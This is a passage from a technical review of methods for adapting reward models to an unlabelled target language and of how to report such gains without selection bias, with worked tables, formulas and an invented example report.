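Wu and Choudhury also describe how DIAL could fail. In one test, a reward model has to pick the odd one out from five foods, such as the apple among four desserts. The labelled questions share one majority category, and the target questions have a different one. Over 20 combinations of categories, the source-only model was right 31.8% of the time and DIAL 55.9%, compared with 20% for guessing.

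Now suppose every source question has four fruits and a vegetable, and every target question has four vegetables and a fruit. A model could learn to pick whichever answer is not a fruit, which is always right on the source and always wrong on the target. Alignment doesn't necessarily prevent this. If each question supplies one preferred and one rejected answer, half the answers are fruits in both domains, so an embedding that encodes only whether an answer is a fruit is perfectly aligned. With that embedding, both parts of DIAL's loss can be low even though the model gets every target question wrong.

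The researchers suggest making the target data more varied so the model has to learn what an odd one out is. For the team, that means collecting Korean prompts on many subjects.

### Adapting during reinforcement learning

Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL to keep a reward model up to date with a policy's changing answers. They used 227 prompts that a chatbot should either answer or refuse, including some that only sound harmful, such as one asking how to kill a Python process. After each epoch of PPO, they collected one new answer per prompt and adapted the reward model using these answers as the unlabelled target data.

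The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on a held-out set, as judged by a larger language model that checked whether it had complied or refused. The paper shows these gains as curves over three seeds but gives no headline figure. DIAL's learning rates were also halved every five epochs, which the paper reports didn't help ordinary PPO. The idea is promising for the team, whose reward model will have to score a changing Korean assistant, but one small task with clear right answers provides little evidence about over-optimization in open-ended conversation.

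### Letting a stronger model supply the preferences

A team can also use unlabelled prompts by having a stronger model answer them and treating its answers as the preferred ones. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares this pseudo-labelling with other ways of adapting to a new domain. The study measures the quality of the trained language models' answers, not the accuracy of reward models. Of its five preference-training methods, PPO and GRPO use a separate reward model, while DPO, KTO and ORPO train the language model directly on preferences.

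In the harder of two tasks, the source domain was summaries of Reddit posts and the target domain was summaries of news articles. The table shows how often another language model, GPT-5-nano, preferred the trained model's news summary to the human-written one. "Target examples" means the model was first fine-tuned on human-written news summaries and then, except in the first row, trained on Reddit preferences. Diversity is one minus the average similarity between 16 summaries of the same article.

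| Method | Win rate, target examples | Win rate, pseudo-labels | Diversity, target examples | Diversity, pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 54.9% | 83.4% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 56.8% | 78.5% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 56.4% | 83.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 57.1% | 82.4% | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 60.1% | 61.4% | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 63.1% | 80.2% | 0.31 | 0.25 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of data usually mattered more than the choice of method. Pseudo-labels raised the win rate by 17 to 28 points for every method except PPO, while the methods trained on target examples were all within about 8 points of one another. But most of the models trained on pseudo-labels lost diversity, writing nearly the same summary every time. PPO's results with pseudo-labels are uncertain because the paper gives its win rate on Reddit summaries as 71.9% in the table and 31.9% in the text.

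The win rates probably overstate how much pseudo-labelling would help real users. Karouzos and colleagues created each training pair by marking the stronger model's answer as better than the human-written one, without anyone comparing the two. They then had a judge compare the trained models' answers with human-written ones. Training and testing therefore both rewarded writing more like a strong language model than like the human reference. Plain fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers had the highest win rate, so the preference step added nothing here. A tenth of the pseudo-labelled data worked about as well as all of it, which also suggests that the models were mainly copying a style.

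The other task moved from engineering questions to cooking questions, and quality dropped little. One model trained only on engineering preferences explained the vegetables under a roast turkey as a way to manage fat and heat. The researchers suggest that their judge rewards structure and confidence and may miss whether an answer suits the new domain. They didn't run a large human evaluation.

They fixed the hyperparameters in advance and reported the final checkpoint, so they didn't use target results to choose either. But they tried only one setting for each preference method, and better tuning could change how the methods rank.

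### Staying close to the pretrained model

Representation anchoring, or ANCHOR, uses no target data at all. Le and colleagues developed it for weak-to-strong training, in which a small reward model trained on the original labels supplies the labels for a larger one. They suspect that the larger model loses generally useful features as it learns from one dataset, so they keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalize the reward model for drifting away from it:

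loss = preference loss + λ × average squared distance from the frozen copy's features.

The distance covers only the tokens of the responses, in the model's last layer. The table shows pairwise accuracy for models trained on HelpSteer3.

| Base model and training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic's data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, weak labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Llama, weak labels with ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
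| Llama, human labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen, weak labels | 72.7% | 59.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen, weak labels with ANCHOR | 76.1% | 56.8% | 72.1% |
| Qwen, human labels | 79.2% | 58.4% | 71.9% |

Anchoring raised accuracy on Anthropic's data by 6.8 points with Llama but lowered it by 2.6 points with Qwen. Across all 24 transfers between helpfulness or harmlessness datasets, it improved accuracy by an average of 0.9 points over ordinary weak-to-strong training. The anchored models were still 5.5 points less accurate than models trained on the target dataset's own labels.

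Most of that gap comes from the change of dataset. Models trained on the original source labels already had an average gap of 5.2 points, and switching to weak labels with anchoring added only 0.2. ANCHOR therefore nearly eliminates the extra gap from weak labels on average, but leaves the transfer problem mostly unsolved. The team already has human labels in English, so it could train an anchored model on those. Le and colleagues didn't report that experiment, and anchoring adds only about 14% to training time.

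The researchers chose λ by accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 data, used the same value for every dataset and model family, and evaluated the final checkpoint after three epochs. A team without target labels could follow the same procedure. The smallest of the three values they tried, 0.0001, performed best, so an even weaker anchor might work better.

### Making preference pairs without annotators

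*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, describes reward models that score descriptions of images and are trained without human preference labels from any domain. The researchers took captions from the web and made a worse version of each by changing a detail, such as turning a red fence blue. They froze a model that reads images and text, and trained a small linear layer on its internal features to score the original caption higher than the altered one.

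The largest version reached 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of human preferences, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The two models scored about the same on two other benchmarks. The paper cites a similar method for text, which treats the real continuation of a web page as the preferred response and continuations from other pages as the rejected ones.

The researchers did use labels from one benchmark to choose which of the frozen model's layers to read. They treated that benchmark as development data and kept the other two for testing. The choice raised the score by 5.8 points over using the last layer. The other hyperparameters hardly mattered. Across 540 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and reward scale, every model reached at least 99.5% on held-out caption pairs, and choosing among them by accuracy on other data changed the benchmark score by only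 0.03 points.

The choice of pairs had a much larger effect on what the models learned. Two models trained on different subsets of the edited captions scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of the development benchmark, but differed by 6.4 points at spotting descriptions of things not in the image. Another model was trained on human-written captions paired with a language model's captions, with the human one always marked as better. It scored 36.0%, well below chance, because it had learned to recognize which caption a human wrote. The pseudo-labels that Karouzos and colleagues used contain a similar clue in reverse, since the stronger model's answer is always marked as better.

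Editing a single detail avoids this problem because the two texts barely differ in author, style or length. The Korean pairs with a known error, suggested earlier for testing, could therefore also be used for training. The reward model would then learn about factual errors from natural Korean text instead of translations.

Even length bias can remain. On a benchmark category where length gives away the answer, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter model, trained with the same method, scored 18.7%. One tended to favor shorter responses and the other longer ones. The team should check any reward model trained this way for length bias before using it.

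The edited captions also didn't help the models choose the most accurate of 16 new captions. For that task, the researchers trained on pairs of the language model's own outputs, labeled by an automatic checker. The share of chosen captions that mentioned an object missing from the image fell by 5.1 points compared with the language model's default captions, but accuracy on VL-RewardBench also fell, from 67.9% to 61.5%. The same checker supplied the labels and measured the result, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of error. For Korean tax questions, the team could write a program that checks amounts and form numbers in its own assistant's answers, train on pairs labeled by that program, and keep a separate set of human-checked answers for the final test.

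## How to report a reward model's gain honestly

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true Korean accuracy of 65%. Researchers test them on the same 1,000 labelled pairs and report the highest score. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) = 1.5 percentage points,

so some checkpoints score above 65% by luck, and the researchers pick the luckiest. On average, the score they report is about 2.8 points too high if the checkpoints' errors are independent, and about 1.3 points too high if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Either would be a large part of a gain the size of DIAL's four points.

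### How much picking the best checkpoint adds

Both figures come from splitting each checkpoint's error into two parts:

error of checkpoint i = s × (√ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × E_i).

Here, s is the standard error and ρ is the correlation between any two checkpoints' errors. C is luck that all the checkpoints share, such as an unusually easy set of test pairs, and E_i is luck specific to checkpoint i. C and the E_i are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

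Shared luck moves all 20 scores together, so it doesn't affect which one is highest, and it averages zero. The largest of 20 independent standard normal values averages 1.87. The expected inflation is therefore

1.87 × s × √(1 − ρ),

which is 2.8 points for ρ = 0 and 1.3 points for ρ = 0.8.

Researchers can estimate ρ without labels. If two checkpoints have the same accuracy p and disagree on a share D of the pairs, then 1 − ρ = D / (2p(1 − p)). For example, two checkpoints with 65% accuracy and a correlation of 0.8 disagree on about 9% of pairs. The table shows the expected inflation, in percentage points, for 1,000 test pairs.

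| Disagreement between checkpoints | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.5% (independent errors) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 9% (correlation of 0.8) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

These figures assume equally good checkpoints, which is close to the worst case. Simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026) show that the bias is largest with small samples and near-ties, and small when one option is clearly best. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this bias in their own automated machine-learning program, which searches for a good model for a table of data. On classification tasks, picking by test accuracy inflated the result by 0.27 points on average, compared with an upper bound of 1.30 from a standard formula that ignores the luck candidate models share. The inflation was zero on two thirds of the datasets, because choosing without the test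 scores would have found the same model, but it was 3.25 points on one dataset.

Public leaderboards have the same problem. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, which tests language models on 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, re-ranked all 173 models on them, and measured how far the winner's score on each draw exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling this excess to 500 tasks, they estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

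The inflation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N test pairs, so reducing it from 1.3 points to 0.5 would take about 6,300 pairs. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of pairs and measuring it on another is easier and removes the bias entirely. Statistical corrections are less dependable. Xu and colleagues' correction reduced the average error for first place from 2.38 points to 0.73 on held-out tasks, and some corrections overshot in the *Valuing Winners* simulations.

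### DomainBed's two recommendations

Fresh test pairs can confirm that a checkpoint chosen with Korean labels is really better, but they don't help a team without labels find such a checkpoint.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made two recommendations about this problem when they introduced DomainBed. The first is that a domain generalization algorithm "should be responsible for specifying a model selection method." They argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that it requires assumptions about how the target data relates to the source data. If an algorithm comes without a selection method, its users have to make those assumptions themselves.

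Second, researchers should label oracle-selected results as such and state how they limited access to the target domain. Without a limit, "oracle selection" could include training on the target labels. DomainBed limited its oracle to 20 settings and final checkpoints, used a fifth of the target data for selection, and measured final accuracy on the rest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention another possible safeguard, adding random noise to each accuracy before the developer sees it.

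A report should also define "oracle". Dong and colleagues use the word for a model trained on target labels, which is a different reference point from a model selected using those labels.

### What to fix before training

Researchers should write down the selection rule before anyone looks at target accuracy. Choosing a validator afterwards amounts to oracle selection. In the medical-imaging tests, for example, picking the best validator for each scenario required target labels. Late changes are also common elsewhere. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of research on one new class of models, found that at least seven of 27 papers had changed a design, metric or threshold after an evaluation. In one, a series of redesigns raised a correlation from 0.576 to 0.797.

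The baseline and the new method need equal tuning budgets, both in the number of settings tried and in the compute actually used. Zhang and Zhao's program appeared to beat two established ones on 59.4% of datasets in the sample they later re-ran. Its limit was 60 seconds per dataset, but in the original tests it typically ran for 120, while the other two ran for 62 and 70. With equal compute and no selection on test data, its win rate fell to 34.3%, and it no longer had a significant lead over either program. Selection on test data accounted for only about five points of that drop, and unequal compute for most of the rest.

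The source-only model belongs in the candidate pool, to show whether the selection rule selects it when adaptation fails. When Ericsson and colleagues tried this, several validators did not select it.

Researchers should split the target data into separate parts for adapting, selecting and testing. An adapted model may fit the prompts it was adapted on too closely, and a validator that uses the same prompts would give it a higher score for doing so. If researchers also report oracle selection, they need one labelled set for choosing the model and another for the final test.

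### What to report afterwards

A report should show results under label-free and oracle selection side by side, with the baseline selected the same way in each case. The table shows what can happen otherwise, using results from Xiong and colleagues for a shift between two collections of brain scans.

| Selection rule | Source-only | Best-scoring adapted model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 88.2% | 93.2% | +5.0 |
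| DEVN | 80.9% | 85.7% | +4.8 |
| Source error | 81.2% | 84.4% | +3.2 |
| InfoMax | 84.2% | 83.2% | −1.0 |

Comparing the oracle's adapted model with the source-only model that DEVN chose would give a gain of 12.3 points, more than twice the gain when either rule chooses both models. The accuracies varied by several points between data splits, so the differences between validators are uncertain. Ericsson and colleagues found the same effect across a larger set of 21 image shifts, where oracle selection alone raised the source-only model's accuracy from 63.5% to 65.6%.

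Each repeat of an experiment should redo the whole hyperparameter search. Retraining one chosen setting with new seeds shows how much training varies, but not whether one method had a lucky search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew new settings for each repeat for this reason. Dong and colleagues searched once and retrained the winning setting with two more seeds, so their averages still depend partly on luck in that search.

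Any gain should come with a paired confidence interval, calculated from the differences between two models on the same pairs. Twelve of the 27 papers in the *Typed Decision Models* audit gave no interval or significance test for their headline results. If several pairs share a prompt, the calculation should treat each prompt as a cluster, because a model that gets one pair wrong will often get the others wrong too. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, cites work in which clustered standard errors were more than three times as large as unclustered ones.

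Researchers also have to say what the interval refers to. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. A team launching in Korean wants an interval for the wider population.

A report should also give the result for each domain and make the worst one easy to find. In Dong and colleagues' tests on motor faults, a method called RNA-Net beat ERM by 0.3 points on average but was 3.0 points worse under one of the four operating conditions.

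The last item to report is how often anyone consulted target labels. Zhang and Zhao suggest tracing the test data through the code and counting each time a decision step reads a number computed from that data. They also recommend reporting the number of candidates, so readers can estimate how much the result may be inflated. Researchers also make decisions outside the code, so the count should include any results they looked at before changing the method. In *Best Practice* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network of government AI evaluation bodies, asks evaluators who refine a test to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

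### A report for an invented reward model

Suppose researchers have developed a way to adapt reward models using unlabelled text. They designed it on Japanese data and kept the Korean labels for the final study, which they report as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline | ERM on the same English pairs and base model, selected by held-out English accuracy |
| Label-free rule, fixed in advance | Drop candidates more than two points below the best in English, then take the one that agrees most with the ensemble |
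| Tuning | 20 random settings per recipe, final checkpoints only; 400 GPU-hours for ERM and 450 for adaptation |
| Candidate pool | 20 adapted models and the selected ERM model |
| Unlabelled Korean pairs per repeat | 10,000 for adapting and 5,000 for selecting |
| Labelled Korean pairs per repeat | 500 for oracle selection and 1,000 for testing |
| Repeats | Five, each with a new search, new seeds and new Korean pairs |
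| Uses of Korean labels per repeat | 40 models scored for oracle selection, up to 4 scored on the test pairs |

Both recipes face the same test pairs in each repeat. The five gains under label-free selection are 2.9, 2.0, 1.1, 0.0 and −1.0 points. The zero comes from a repeat in which the rule chose the ERM model. The gains average 1.0 point, with a standard deviation of 1.55, so the 95% interval is

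1.0 ± 2.78 × 1.55/√5, or −0.9 to 2.9 points.

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only five repeats. The researchers calculate the other intervals in the same way.

| Korean test result | ERM | Adapted | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle selection | 67.5% | 71.5% | +4.0 | 2.3 to 5.7 |
| Label-free selection | 66.0% | 67.0% | +1.0 | −0.9 to 2.9 |
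| Label-free: small talk | 67.0% | 70.0% | +3.0 | −0.1 to 6.1 |
| Label-free: health | 65.0% | 67.0% | +2.0 | −1.0 to 5.0 |
| Label-free: coding | 71.0% | 72.5% | +1.5 | −1.2 to 4.2 |
| Label-free: tax (worst domain) | 61.0% | 58.5% | −2.5 | −5.6 to 0.6 |

The researchers could defend this sentence: "Without Korean labels for selection, the adapted model was 1.0 point more accurate than tuned ERM (95% interval −0.9 to 2.9), so we can't conclude that it was better; with 500 labels for selection, it led by 4.0 points (2.3 to 5.7)." They couldn't honestly write that their method "improves Korean accuracy by four points without Korean labels", because that gain required 500 labels. They should also warn readers that accuracy may have fallen on tax questions.

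The selection gap is 4.5 points for the adapted models and 1.5 for ERM. Adaptation produced better models, but the selection rule often didn't select them, so the researchers would probably gain more from improving the rule than from changing the training method again.

### Objections to strict reporting

Oracle results are worth publishing because a bad validator can hide a good training method in label-free results. Xiong and colleagues needed both kinds of result to conclude that adaptation usually works in medical imaging and that selection is the main obstacle. But an oracle result describes what a method could achieve with labels. A team that has 500 Korean labels could also add them to the training data, so a fair test would compare the oracle-selected model with one trained on those labels.

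Cost is a more serious objection. The invented study trains 200 reward models, which few groups could afford with a very large base model. Cutting the repeats from five to three would save 80 runs, but would double the width of the interval if the spread between repeats stayed the same. Ericsson and colleagues tried only ten settings per algorithm because adapting many models is expensive. NAAIMES treats it as an open research question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

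Some parts of the protocol require no extra training, such as writing down the selection rule, keeping a separate test set and counting label use. Researchers can also use 20 finished runs to estimate what a developer limited to five runs would get, by repeatedly drawing five at random and applying the rule to them. They can search with a small base model and train the large one once, as long as they say that the interval comes from the small model.

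A group that can run only one search can still give an interval for the candidates it found. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompts, using a fixed shortlist for each of 11 language models. It repeatedly splits the test questions, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. Reporting the best prompt's score instead gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value. Part of that difference is a real benefit of choosing the best prompt, because the paper's weights barely favor the better prompts. A simpler check picked the best prompt on half the questions and scored it on the other half. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best prompt's score on all the questions, and this difference is a better guide to how much selection inflates the score. Neither method shows what a second search would have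 found.

Strict reporting can also make a new result hard to compare with older ones. If earlier papers used oracle selection, a label-free score will look worse even when the method is better. Reporting both scores solves most of this problem and can take little extra computation. Zhang and Zhao recorded the old and new measures during the same search, usually with one extra prediction per candidate.

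A comparison of reward models can be fair even if each method uses its own selection rule, because the rule is part of what a team would deploy. The test pairs, the accuracy measure and the tuning budget should be the same for every method. NAAIMES makes a similar distinction for language models, where evaluators should always score outputs in the same way but may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know what it can do.
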